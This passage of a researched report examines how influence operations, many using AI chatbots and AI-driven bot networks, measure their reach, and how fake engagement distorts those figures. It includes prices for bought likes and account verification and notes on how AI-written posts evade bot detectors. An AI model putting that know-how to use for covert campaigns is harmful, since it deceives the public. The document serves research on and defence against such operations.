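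Three of the nine case summaries in Meta's later report describe networks that engaged with their own posts. The largest of the three was an Israeli operation, probably working for several clients, with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Clusters of automated accounts used AI to write comments that suited each post on the network's main accounts. The operators called this tactic "Mother-Child", and Meta says it was meant to increase the main accounts' reach. Two Iranian networks, one aimed at African countries and the other at Azerbaijan, also used fake accounts to boost their own posts.

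Meta did not report what share of the comments came from inside any of these networks, but its totals show that the Israeli operation's own accounts were at most a tiny share of its Instagram followers. About 248,000 accounts followed the operation on Instagram. Even if all 1,044 of its own Instagram accounts had done so, they would have made up less than half of one per cent. The rest were real people, purchased followers or other people's bots. A campaign's own accounts can therefore write most of the comments under a post while making up very few of its followers, so a finding about fake comments doesn't necessarily apply to followers.

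One Russian network ran opinion polls alongside its propaganda. While it was promoting favourable articles about the Russian presidential representative Kirill Dmitriev, for example, it ran a survey on whether Americans viewed him positively. Polls measure opinion more directly than likes do, but this network's polls often used leading questions, and it turned the results into advertisements. The operators may have cared more about having a statistic to publish than about learning what people thought.

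X has disclosed much less. In August 2026 it announced finding a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which were attacking American data centres, but it gave no figures for engagement or reach. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, Darren Linvill of Clemson University then searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts and at least 59 accounts, all with zero engagement, and connected them to the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign OpenAI had already exposed. Linvill concluded that "no real humans saw these posts". Zero engagement doesn't quite prove that, since people scroll past most of what they see, and he had found fewer than a third of the 200 accounts.

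### Networks that researchers mapped from outside

The Indiana botnet is known as fox8, after a fake news website it promoted. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found it because its operator made a mistake. ChatGPT often identifies itself as an AI language model when it refuses a request, and some accounts had posted these refusals as tweets. They searched for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts, then checked 100 by hand and judged that 76 were probably people quoting ChatGPT. Some of the remaining accounts repeatedly linked to the same three suspicious websites. A search for those links found 1,140 accounts, which mostly promoted cryptocurrency.

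The fox8 bots followed each other heavily. Each had 74 followers on average, of which about 14, or roughly a fifth, were other fox8 bots, and some of the rest may also have been bots. Yang and Menczer also checked, for every possible pair of accounts, whether one had replied to the other. The chance was 0.2 per cent for two fox8 bots and 0.016 per cent for two accounts in a comparison group that had also posted the ChatGPT phrase. The bots were therefore about 12 times as likely to reply to one another, which is good evidence of self-engagement. This doesn't measure what share of their replies went to other fox8 bots, because a pair counts once however many replies it exchanged, and the bots also replied to, retweeted and liked accounts outside the network.

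By contrast, a political network that Clemson University exposed a year later replied only to genuine users. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, describe at least 686 accounts on X that used AI to support Donald Trump and take sides in several congressional races. They identified the model and some of its instructions from text that the accounts had posted by accident. The network's more than 130,000 posts, all of them replies, received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one response for every 23 posts. Most of its few followers seemed to be fake.

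Linvill and Warren did not break down those likes and reposts by source. They found that the accounts never answered people who replied to them, so the software was not using conversations to test or improve its arguments. They compared the network to yard signs, which work, if at all, by being seen. A typical post had several dozen views, which could add up to several million across 130,000 posts. A campaign of this kind can reach real people while getting almost no feedback from them.

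The largest study of bots engaging with bots is about spam. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) examined posts that X had classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026, and looked for accounts that in fact wrote mostly in Chinese. They counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one had posted it more than three times, and an account as coordinated if at least half of its posts were such texts. They found 734,173 coordinated accounts that had produced about 495 million coordinated posts, overwhelmingly on subjects other than politics.

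The researchers then looked at who replied to, reposted or quoted the coordinated posts. In the large cascades they could observe (a cascade is a post and all the reactions that follow from it), most reactions came from coordinated accounts. Posts that the researchers classed as potentially harmful or illegal drew a comparatively high share of their reactions from outside the mainly Chinese-language population.

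This is the best evidence so far that fake accounts can supply most of the response to a popular post, but it has two important limits. The archive recorded reactions only for posts with at least 1,000 reactions, and a sample of posts with very high totals is likely to include many that bots had pushed that high. The study also covers hundreds of thousands of accounts that may have many different owners. When one spam account reposts another, the owner could be boosting their own account, the repost could have been bought, or it could have come from a stranger's bot.

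Ichikawa and colleagues' method of finding the accounts seems to have worked well. By the time they checked, X had suspended 96.8 per cent of the coordinated accounts, against 22 per cent of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. They treat this as supporting evidence only, because X does not publish its reasons for suspensions and may have been reacting to the same repetition.

Coordinated accounts aren't always fake. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025) studied the 2019 British election and classed two accounts as coordinated if their retweets were among the most similar one per cent of pairs, a definition that committed party activists could easily meet. They found that links between coordinated accounts and other users never made up more than about half of the links in a cascade, however many coordinated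 accounts took part. They concluded that adding more coordinated accounts eventually stops drawing in other users. That may be right, but the ceiling alone is weak evidence for it, because links between the two groups would not exceed half even if accounts were linked at random.

*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found that retweets made up at least 95 per cent of all activity in eight of the 11 coordinated groups it studied. This might suggest automation, but the paper leaves confirmation to further work.

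Researchers have also found covert networks that reached people. Clemson University's *Hiding Under the Kilt* describes a network that promoted Scottish independence and narratives linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Most of its posts got little engagement, but many went viral, and the researchers objected to judging such operations by their median post. They are right about reach, since one post with a million views reaches more people than a thousand posts with none. As with Fish Food's tweets, though, the operator might not know why some posts spread and others didn't.

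The accounts have since turned to the war between Iran, the United States and Israel. In *From Texas to Tehran*, Murray and Linvill (2026) describe personas that claimed to live in places from Texas to Scotland. The Jerusalem Post reports at least 61 accounts and 59,403 original posts on X, with thousands of reposts. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) traced more than 50 fake profiles that used AI to urge Iranians to revolt. Organic engagement seemed limited, though some posts had tens of thousands of views.

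### Bots that respond to other people's posts

The Clemson network was self-contained only from its operator's point of view. Senator Tammy Baldwin, one of its targets, received attacks from accounts she neither ran nor paid for. If her staff had used the replies to judge how voters felt about a policy, they would have counted bot replies as voters' opinions. An influence campaign could make the same mistake with replies from bots it doesn't run.

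Some networks seek out posts that are already attracting attention. In 2024 the Australian security firm CyberCX found one it called Green Cicada, made up of at least 5,000 accounts on X, most of them dormant, that a single AI system almost certainly controlled. *Green Cicada Network* (CyberCX, 2024) reports that the system reworded other people's divisive posts as its own and engaged with the originals to amplify them. A campaign that posted something divisive could therefore have received likes from Green Cicada with no connection to it. CyberCX judged that a more mature version would be extremely difficult for anyone but X to detect. In early 2026, *A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) described a new set of AI-assisted accounts, very likely Chinese, as the network's return.

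Two campaigns can also end up on the same pages by accident. DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign, target the same Philippine Facebook* (2026) describes a pro-government network that accused Filipino activists of links to communist insurgents, and a Chinese network that used the same activists' Facebook pages to attack the government. The two operated independently. Anyone who measured public anger by counting comments on those pages would have combined comments from two opposed operations with any from real people.

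In another Philippine case, the Chinese Embassy attacked the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism in a Facebook post. PCIJ (2026) traced the engagement with the post and uncovered a coordinated local network. It is unclear whether the network acted on its own initiative. If it did, embassy staff might have mistaken its support for public approval.

Menczer points out that platforms pay for engaging content whether a person or an AI made it, which rewards people for running commercial accounts that post and reply to strangers at scale. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of the response to a typical political post comes from such accounts. In Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), Linvill said that bots were still a small percentage of the accounts posting about politics, and that the person at the other end was probably real. He said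 this two years ago, however, and a small share of accounts can produce a much larger share of replies.

### Moltbook, a network for AI agents

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. People were supposed only to watch. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) analysed 447,043 comments from the forum's first weeks and found that four accounts had produced 32 per cent of them, often within a second of each other. After the platform intervened, those accounts' share of activity fell to 0.5 per cent.

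Engagement on Moltbook was plentiful but shallow. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), based on the first three and a half days, found that 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply and that more than a third of messages were exact copies of a few templates. The instructions given to the agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) help explain this. Each agent was told to fetch the 25 newest posts, comment on three that interested it, and upvote whatever it found interesting. An agent following these instructions will leave three comments even if all 25 posts are dull, so a comment shows only that the post was recent and interested the agent more than some of the others.

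Li reported that posts following suggestions in Moltbook's own instruction file received 4.9 times as much engagement as other posts. Software that learned from those totals would have started following the same suggestions. That may increase engagement from Moltbook's agents, but it has no obvious value for persuading voters.

It is unclear how much of this was bots talking to bots. A security failure revealed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Agents normally woke on a fixed schedule, so Li treated regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign that a person was prompting the agent. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced, and the rest were ambiguous.

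Li tested the method using a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Irregular agents dominated the first six hours after the restart. This supports the idea that their owners were paying closer attention, but it doesn't show that the owners dictated the posts.

These figures should not be applied directly to X or Facebook, where most agents would meet both people and bots and would not share one set of instructions. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not verify that Moltbook's accounts were all non-human, and its most important stated limitation is the lack of a comparison with a human platform. Two findings probably do carry over: a handful of automated accounts can supply a third of all comments when a site sets no limits, and software that comments on a schedule produces engagement that has little to do with a post's merits.

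### How detection errors distort the fake share

All estimates of fake engagement depend on sorting accounts into real and fake, and the sorting mistakes do not cancel out. Suppose the tram campaign's post has 1,000 replies, each from a different account. A researcher runs a detector that catches 70 per cent of fake accounts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of real ones. The estimate then depends on how many of the accounts are actually fake.

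| Replies that are really fake | Fakes caught | Real people wrongly flagged | Estimated fake share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 35 | 95 | 13% |
| 200 (20%) | 140 | 80 | 22% |
| 600 (60%) | 420 | 40 | 46% |

The same detector more than doubles the apparent share of fake activity in a mostly genuine discussion and makes a mostly fake one look mostly genuine. Its estimate is close to the truth when the mix is more even, because its false positives and false negatives happen to be about equal in number.

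A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the estimate. If *m* is the measured share, *c* the share of fakes the detector catches and *w* the share of real accounts it wrongly flags, the true share is (*m* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*). In the last row, this gives (0.46 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 60 per cent.

But the correction works only if the detector's error rates are right for the accounts being measured. If the campaign switches to a newer AI model and the detector now catches only 40 per cent of fakes, the measured share drops to 28 per cent, and the old correction turns that into 30 per cent, half the true figure. *TeleTwin* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-powered campaigns on Telegram, cites work in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy on a simulated AI botnet. It also notes that AI can word every message in a campaign differently. That would defeat a search for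 repeated text like the one in the study of Chinese-language spam.

Errors in real use can be much larger than in this example. Botometer, then a standard tool for detecting bots on Twitter, detected almost none of the fox8 accounts. Yang and Menczer then built a detector from OpenAI's AI-text classifier, and it did fairly well on a test set that was half fox8 bots and half people. But it also flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts, or 41 per cent. The researchers believed that AI-powered bots were still rare, and when they checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. If nearly all the random accounts were real, about 41 per cent of the replies to a post would have appeared fake even when none were.

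The mistakes were also uneven. Very short texts such as "thank you" and "amen" scored high, so a post that drew brief thanks from real supporters would appear to have more fake engagement than one that started an argument.

Researchers can bias their results before they run a detector by how they choose accounts to study. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, a study of Iranian narratives on the social network Bluesky, used "limited organic engagement" as one of several signs that an account was suspicious. This is a reasonable way to find likely fakes, but a sample chosen this way will tend to show that fake accounts get little real engagement, because the researchers were less likely to select accounts that got a lot.

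## What operators' own records counted as success

A campaign's staff know which accounts they run and what engagement they have bought, so they could estimate more accurately than most outside researchers how many real people responded. Outsiders rarely see what the staff actually count or what they tell their superiors. The exceptions come from leaked files and from operators who had ChatGPT write their internal reports, which allowed OpenAI to read them.

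### Fifty thousand posts on Western platforms

Someone associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to polish regular status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign critics of the Chinese Communist Party. According to the user, 300 people worked on these operations in one province alone, other provinces had similar teams, and together they used thousands of accounts. The passages OpenAI quoted in February 2026 mostly describe activity rather than results. But according to one update, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts had received over 300 shares or comments.

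That is less than 0.3 per cent of the posts. The figure is unflattering, which makes it more believable. An official who just wanted to look busy could have reported only the 50,000 posts.

Even the 150 may not all be successes. A network with thousands of accounts can supply 300 comments by itself, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the unit excluded comments from its own accounts. The threshold also discards information, because a post with 290 comments from real people would count as a failure, just like a post with none.

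OpenAI had no list of the 50,000 posts and could not check the figure directly, so it looked for one operation that the reports described in detail. In October 2025 the user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI searched for a hashtag from that report and found it on X, on the blogging site Blogspot and on Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing artwork. The tweets and Pixiv posts typically had no engagement. The most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. One YouTube channel had posted the same video of Takaichi three times, and no copy had more than four views.

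These findings fit the unit's own figures, in which more than 99.7 per cent of posts missed the threshold. But OpenAI examined only one operation, and only the part that remained online. The user recorded that platforms had taken down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

The operators' hashtag, which means "right-wing symbiont", was slightly unidiomatic Japanese. By November, accounts were posting the same memes under a more natural version, and OpenAI thought the same operators had probably updated it. Because the posts had so few views, the operators are more likely to have heard from someone with better Japanese than to have compared results.

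### The Social Design Agency's files

The Social Design Agency is a Moscow company with close ties to the Russian state. It was one of the main organisations behind Doppelganger, a campaign that began in 2022 and used copies of real news websites to weaken support for Ukraine. In 2024, European journalists obtained a large set of the agency's internal files, which included detailed counts of its output. Euromaidan Press reports that the agency made 31,059 posts, 4,641 videos, 2,516 memes and 1,455 articles over four months of that year. It also produced 33.9 million comments, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Leaked Kremlin files reveal efforts to sway 2024 EU elections*.

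That is about 280,000 comments a day. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes two of them, both posted under the identities of women the agency had invented. A German woman complained that her country's industry needed cheaper energy, and an American woman of the same age objected to spending taxpayers' money on Ukraine and Israel.

The agency made about 850 comments for every piece of other content, but they were not all placed under its own posts. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the United States, reports that the agency used its bot network to bombard Ukrainian state institutions and media. For the people running those pages, many of the comments were therefore bot engagement from outside.

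The total of 33.9 million comments measures the agency's output, not the public's response. But the agency's goals were about public opinion, such as making more than half of Germans "unwilling to sacrifice their well-being for the sake of defeating Russia". An opinion poll could show whether Germans were moving in that direction, but it could not easily separate the agency's influence from the effect of high heating bills.

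The agency also advertised itself with a video in the style of a film trailer, described by Laine and Morozova (2024), two of the journalists who investigated the leak. Ilya Gambashidze, who led the project, appears in a camouflage hoodie, takes off his sunglasses and sits down at a computer, while the agency promises "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks" in on-screen text.

Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins University professor who had early access to the files, argued in the Foreign Affairs article "The Lies Russia Tells Itself" that the contractors exaggerated their effect. If he is right, they also misled the people paying for the campaign. Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024) discussed the article for the website Lawfare.

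Western observers could be deceived as well. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, a Lund University study based on more than 3,000 of the leaked documents, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) concluded that the campaign's impact had been overestimated. The university's summary more cautiously attributes the overestimate to "some Western analyses". Pamment and Tsurtsumia also found that countermeasures against the agency had not worked as intended, and that the agency had exploited them to strengthen its position.

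An analyst who overstates an influence campaign's reach may give the contractor running it his best evidence that it worked. If the contractor tells his client that the campaign has alarmed Berlin, the client has reason to doubt him. The claim is much easier to believe if a German think tank has published the same thing.

The agency can do harm even if it exaggerates its results. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* draws on a newer leak linking the agency to a false report that received millions of views. If even a modest share of those views came from real people, the report reached a large audience.

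### "Dark Clark" and its reports to superiors

OpenAI named "Dark Clark", the Russian operation in its October 2026 report, after Mia Clark, an invented person who supposedly ran a think tank in Latin America. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to make campaign material. Some of these internal reports took credit for events the operators had nothing to do with, and Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

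It can be hard to establish which of the operators' claims were false. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, writes that they claimed credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against Milei in Buenos Aires. Earlier reporting had linked both to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisations. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology was also behind Dark Clark. If it was, the operators may have been describing their own organisation's work, or one team may have been claiming credit for another's.

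The operators' least plausible claim was largely true. They told their superior that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority. They had instructed the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. They said some schools did so and sent back photographs. NPR found that the Peruvian outlet Extra had reported on one such event. A Polish news report about the event then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning professed supporters of Bandera from entering Poland.

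Dark Clark's superior received reports of real and false successes from the same people, in the same polished prose. OpenAI separated some of them by looking for independent evidence in the press. The superior could have done the same, but only by checking each claim by hand. Claims about graffiti would still have been difficult to settle, because a photograph of graffiti doesn't show who paid for it.

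### Who gains from leaving the fake likes in

Suppose the tram campaign hires an agency for $5,000 a month, on condition that its posts receive at least 20,000 likes. Real residents give them 2,000. The agency can buy the missing 18,000 for less than $180, because OpenAI saw sellers charging under $10 per 1,000. It keeps the contract only if it includes the bought likes in the total it reports.

Only the agency has the receipts, so it could remove most of the contamination by subtracting the engagement it bought, but it would lose $5,000 by doing so. The client could demand the receipts, but may also have a superior to satisfy. An official who must defend the tram budget to a minister would rather report 20,000 likes than 2,000.

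Rid's account of the Social Design Agency fits this pattern, and so do documents from other sellers of influence. The company behind High Five also wrote sales pitches. The main user in Fish Food, the operation linked to Rybar, had ChatGPT translate a list of services for unnamed clients that included "a network of amplifiers". Related proposals for campaigns in Africa estimated budgets of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the proposals, so it may be that nobody bought them, but someone selling such campaigns has an obvious interest in large numbers.

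Despite the incentive to report success, the Chinese unit reported that more than 99.7 per cent of its posts had fallen short. Its staff were apparently officials, not contractors, so their pay may not have depended on the figure. A single update is too little to show that officials generally report more honestly, and the same user also claimed successes in reports that OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove.

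A campaign can inflate its reports and still learn the right lesson. The tram agency could keep two sets of figures, one for the client and an accurate one for itself. It would then know that residents preferred the message about taxes, and could write more posts about taxes while still reporting the bought likes on the posts about shops. Under this contract, though, it has little reason to do so, because a post that residents like earns it no more than one they ignore, provided the total reaches 20,000.

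### Software in place of the contractor

Unlike a contractor, a program doesn't risk losing a fee if it reports low engagement. If it controls all of a campaign's accounts, it can log every like they give and subtract those likes before comparing two messages. The Malaysian platform in Anthropic's report already kept this kind of record. An automated campaign's figures could therefore be less distorted by its own likes than those of a campaign run by a contractor.

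But a person still decides which figure the program should try to raise. A vendor that builds the program and charges clients according to engagement has the same motive as the tram agency to use the displayed total, and the program's settings will reflect that motive. This could be worse than using an ordinary dishonest contractor, because the contractor remembers buying the likes and can ignore them when choosing the next message, while a program that receives only the total can't exclude them.

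Several operations have used chatbots to write internal reports. Neowin's *OpenAI exposes secret propaganda campaigns tied to multiple countries* reports that Sneer Review's operators had ChatGPT write internal reviews of their campaign's performance. The Iranians behind Bogus Bylines also used ChatGPT to draft internal reports, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

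A chatbot that edits such a report works mainly from the operator's account. It can turn "we did the graffiti" into a confident paragraph, but it can't verify who did the graffiti. The exaggeration in Dark Clark's reports probably began with the operators, since contractors exaggerated long before they had chatbots. But a vague or badly written account might once have made a superior suspicious, and a chatbot removes that clue by making every account read well.

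The danger grows if the superior also uses AI, for example to read the monthly reports and recommend where to spend next month's money. If the graffiti is falsely credited to the operation in a report, the AI may recommend more graffiti. Filtering out fake accounts would not prevent this, because no fake account was involved.

A drawback of AI-written reports for operators is that the AI developer can read them. Linvill told NPR that the "Russian underlings" had wanted a shortcut and that the shortcut had helped get them caught. The Chinese user's reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two models that operators can download and run without the developer seeing the output. If operators switch to such models, outsiders may see fewer of these reports.

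### Outcomes that a campaign's own bots cannot easily fake

Some criminals can measure success by the money they receive, which is a much better measure than likes. OpenAI's February 2026 report also describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose operators produced daily reports estimating how much money they could extract from each victim. Political campaigns have no measure as clear as money received, but some of the outcomes they record do depend on an outsider's decision.

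The most common of these successes is an editor's acceptance of an article. According to Antoniuk, the nearly 100 articles from Bogus Bylines appeared in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. That is six or seven a month, which is much slower feedback than the likes a post can collect within minutes. Editors probably made fewer decisions than that, because the total includes articles that one outlet republished from another. They also give little explanation when they accept an article. They may have liked the argument or the prose, or may have needed to fill a page.

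Operators can also buy publication. The services listed in the Rybar case included paid publications in French-language media. If the outlet was paid, publication shows only that the seller delivered what the operator bought, as with purchased likes.

For harassment campaigns, the outcome that matters may be what happens to the target's account. The Chinese user described an effort to get X to restrict the account of Hui Bo, a target with about 11,000 followers. Operators posted abusive replies to provoke him into arguing, then filed thousands of complaints about his responses. They also claimed to have created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so that people searching for him would find the wrong one. When OpenAI checked on 29 November 2025, X had restricted his account, and imitations of it appeared in the search results.

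Fake engagement hardly interferes with this signal, because the operators wanted a restriction and could see whether they had got one without counting likes. But they could not see what had caused it. X might have reacted to the complaints, to Hui's own replies, or to something unrelated, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had filed the complaints. The success was also partial, since Hui was still active on X the next day. The user's reports mention other dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely. OpenAI says such claims "should not be taken lightly", given the physical and psychological harassment the user described. The claims are still ambiguous as feedback, because a person can stop posting for many reasons.

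Operators get faster feedback when a platform removes their accounts. The operation against Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts within days, and bots could not have hidden the loss. But the operator learns from a removal that the platform noticed an account, not whether Japanese readers found the memes convincing.

Fact-checks and official denials are somewhat more common than replies from politicians. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, gives two examples from Dark Clark. In March 2026, the outlet Lupa Media examined a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May, during protests in Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee saying the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it.

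Johnson treats such responses as a sign that a story has become too big to ignore. That is often right, but a government facing protests might deny a rumour about the water supply when only a few thousand people have heard it. A denial can also make people stop believing the story. Bots can also help to provoke a genuine response, since an official or a fact-checker may notice a video because bought views raised its view count.

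A public figure's reply is the rarest of these signals. Among the 30 covert influence operations OpenAI had exposed in two and a half years, Dark Clark was the first it placed in Category Five. The reply was also slow to come, since the operators dated their emails to May and the Polish report that drew the politician's response appeared in early July. By then the story had passed through at least one school, a Peruvian outlet and a Polish one, and it touched on a grievance many Poles already had. An operator trying to repeat the success would have to guess which of these factors had mattered.

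According to FinChannel, the Social Design Agency claimed in its records to have created a meme mocking Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, which Elon Musk shared on X and which received 86,000 reshares. If the claim is true, Musk's decision to share the meme was a real response from an outsider. The reshare count is less informative. As with Fish Food's tweets, it mostly reflects the reach of the account that posted the meme, since almost anything Musk shares reaches a huge audience.

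Some operators stage events themselves. VSquare reports on leaked files that show the agency planning a provocation abroad. A Serbian court convicted three men over it. News coverage of a staged crime is real, and the operators can count the articles. But journalists report crimes whoever commits them, so the coverage is little evidence of whether the intended message got through.

Operators may soon have a quicker signal of this kind. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes the agency's "Project 2026", a plan for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and false think tanks that would shape how both people and AI chatbots understand politics. Anyone can ask a chatbot a question and see within seconds whether it repeats a claim, and likes from fake accounts would not directly change the answer. However, the answer may vary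 with the wording of the question, and it doesn't show whether the claim has persuaded any voters.

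## Experiments that bought or added engagement

Subtracting the 18,000 bought likes on the tram agency's receipts corrects the total only if sellers deliver the number they charge for and bought likes don't affect how real residents respond. Researchers have tested the first condition by buying engagement for their own posts, and the second by adding votes, signatures or comments at random and observing what real users did next.

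### What a buyer receives

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has run the longest series of test purchases. Since 2019 its researchers have repeatedly bought fake engagement for posts they had made up, always on non-political subjects, and counted how much arrived and how long it lasted. For the latest round, reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), they opened 28 fake accounts on seven platforms in autumn 2025, published 126 posts and ordered engagement from ten sellers. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from 30,011 different accounts.

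The researchers reported a cost of €252, or about a quarter of a cent per response. That figure is doubtful, because they give €252 in their summary as the cost of a separate test with advertisements, whose itemised costs add up to almost the same amount. But other prices in the study are just as low. At the rates they found, €10 would buy 156,000 views on X.

On average, 76.5 per cent of an order arrived within 72 hours, compared with about 96 per cent in the 2024 round. The researchers take slower delivery as a sign that platforms are catching more fake accounts. It could also mean that sellers are spacing out deliveries to make the engagement look natural, as at least one seller seems to have done in 2014.

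How much of the engagement lasted depended heavily on the platform.

| Platform | Bought engagement left after four weeks, 2024 | Bought engagement left after four weeks, 2025 | Fake accounts gone after five weeks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 62% | 43% | 82% |
| YouTube | 79% | 56% | 55% |
| TikTok | almost 100% | 68% | 4% |
| VKontakte | 99% | 70% | 96% |
| Facebook | 93% | 79% | 39% |
| Instagram | 99% | 84% | 22% |
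| Bluesky | not tested | 100% | 55% |

The TikTok figure for 2025 is uncertain because the researchers give 83 per cent elsewhere. On the other six platforms, a larger share of the accounts disappeared than of the engagement. The gap was widest on VKontakte, a Russian network, which removed nearly all the accounts but left most of their likes and comments. On Bluesky, more than half the accounts disappeared, but all the responses remained when the researchers last counted them, a week before they checked the accounts. The number of fake accounts a platform has closed is therefore a poor guide to whether the engagement totals on its posts are correct.

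The advertising test showed that the number of comments ordered can also be a poor guide to the number that appear. The researchers ran advertisements from fake accounts and ordered comments for them. The advertisements ended up with 340 per cent of the comments ordered on Instagram, about 25 per cent on X, 21 per cent on YouTube, less than one per cent on Facebook and none on TikTok. If the tram agency ordered 100 comments for an Instagram advertisement, received 340 and subtracted 100, it would credit residents with 240 comments that came from the seller.

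As part of the same project, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues had software write posts, make pictures and videos, publish everything and log the results in a spreadsheet, with no human intervention after the initial set-up. They describe no step in which the logged results changed the next post, so the system was not a closed learning loop, although they call it "fully closed-loop". If they had added that step, the software would have learned largely from engagement they had bought themselves.

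A campaign that runs its own accounts has different costs. Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code from a text message, and sellers with large stocks of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a University of Cambridge index of these fees, with daily prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*, the average fee is 8 US cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram, and 11 cents for TikTok. On Telegram and WhatsApp, where other people can see an account's phone number, it is 89 cents and $1.02 respectively.

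At those prices, the verification codes for 1,000 accounts on X cost about $100. The index does not cover likes, and a newly verified account still needs a name, a picture and some history to be convincing. But a campaign can keep using its own account, unlike a bought like, which counts on only one post.

### Like farms and Facebook's own advertisements

An earlier experiment, *Paying for Likes?* (De Cristofaro, Friedman and colleagues, 2014), compared bought likes with likes gained through Facebook's own advertising. The researchers created 13 empty Facebook pages called "Virtual Electricity", each with a notice asking people not to like it. They promoted five pages with Facebook advertisements and ordered 1,000 likes for each of the other eight from a "like farm", a business that sells likes in bulk, at prices from $15 to $190.

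Two of the eight orders never arrived, although the researchers had paid in advance. The other six brought between 317 and 1,038 likes each. A follow-up, *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017), corrects the totals to 4,453 likes from the farms and 1,769 from the advertisements. One seller filled an order for American likes mostly with accounts in Turkey. Several sellers delivered likes in bursts, including one that supplied more than 700 in four hours. The most expensive, BoostLikes, added them steadily over two weeks, much as an advertisement would.

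The likes from the advertisements also looked suspicious. A typical Facebook user in the researchers' comparison sample had liked 34 pages. Most accounts that responded to the advertisements had liked between 600 and 1,000, much closer to the 1,200 to 1,800 liked by a typical farm account. De Cristofaro and colleagues argued that most of the likes from both sources were fake. They explained the fake likes from the advertisements by arguing that farm accounts also like pages they aren't paid to like, to make their paid likes stand out less. They acknowledge that their notice drove real people away, so an ordinary advertisement would probably attract a larger share of genuine likes.

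If they are right, a campaign can receive fake likes it never ordered, and its purchase records won't show them. The same problem arises in the NATO centre's first round of purchases. NATO StratCom COE's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online* identified fake engagement on 721 political pages and 52 official government pages and treated it as purchased for those pages, though some of it may have been camouflage.

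Facebook seems to have become better at finding such accounts. A month after the 2014 purchases, fewer than two per cent of the farms' accounts had disappeared, including only one from BoostLikes. In the 2025 round, 39 per cent of the accounts on Facebook had disappeared after five weeks. The two studies used different sellers, so the comparison is rough.

### Whether a higher count attracts real people

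A post with many likes may do better because people trust the number, or because the platform shows popular posts to more people. Researchers cannot easily separate either effect from the post's quality by observation alone. Adding votes to randomly chosen posts avoids this problem, because those posts are on average no better than the rest.

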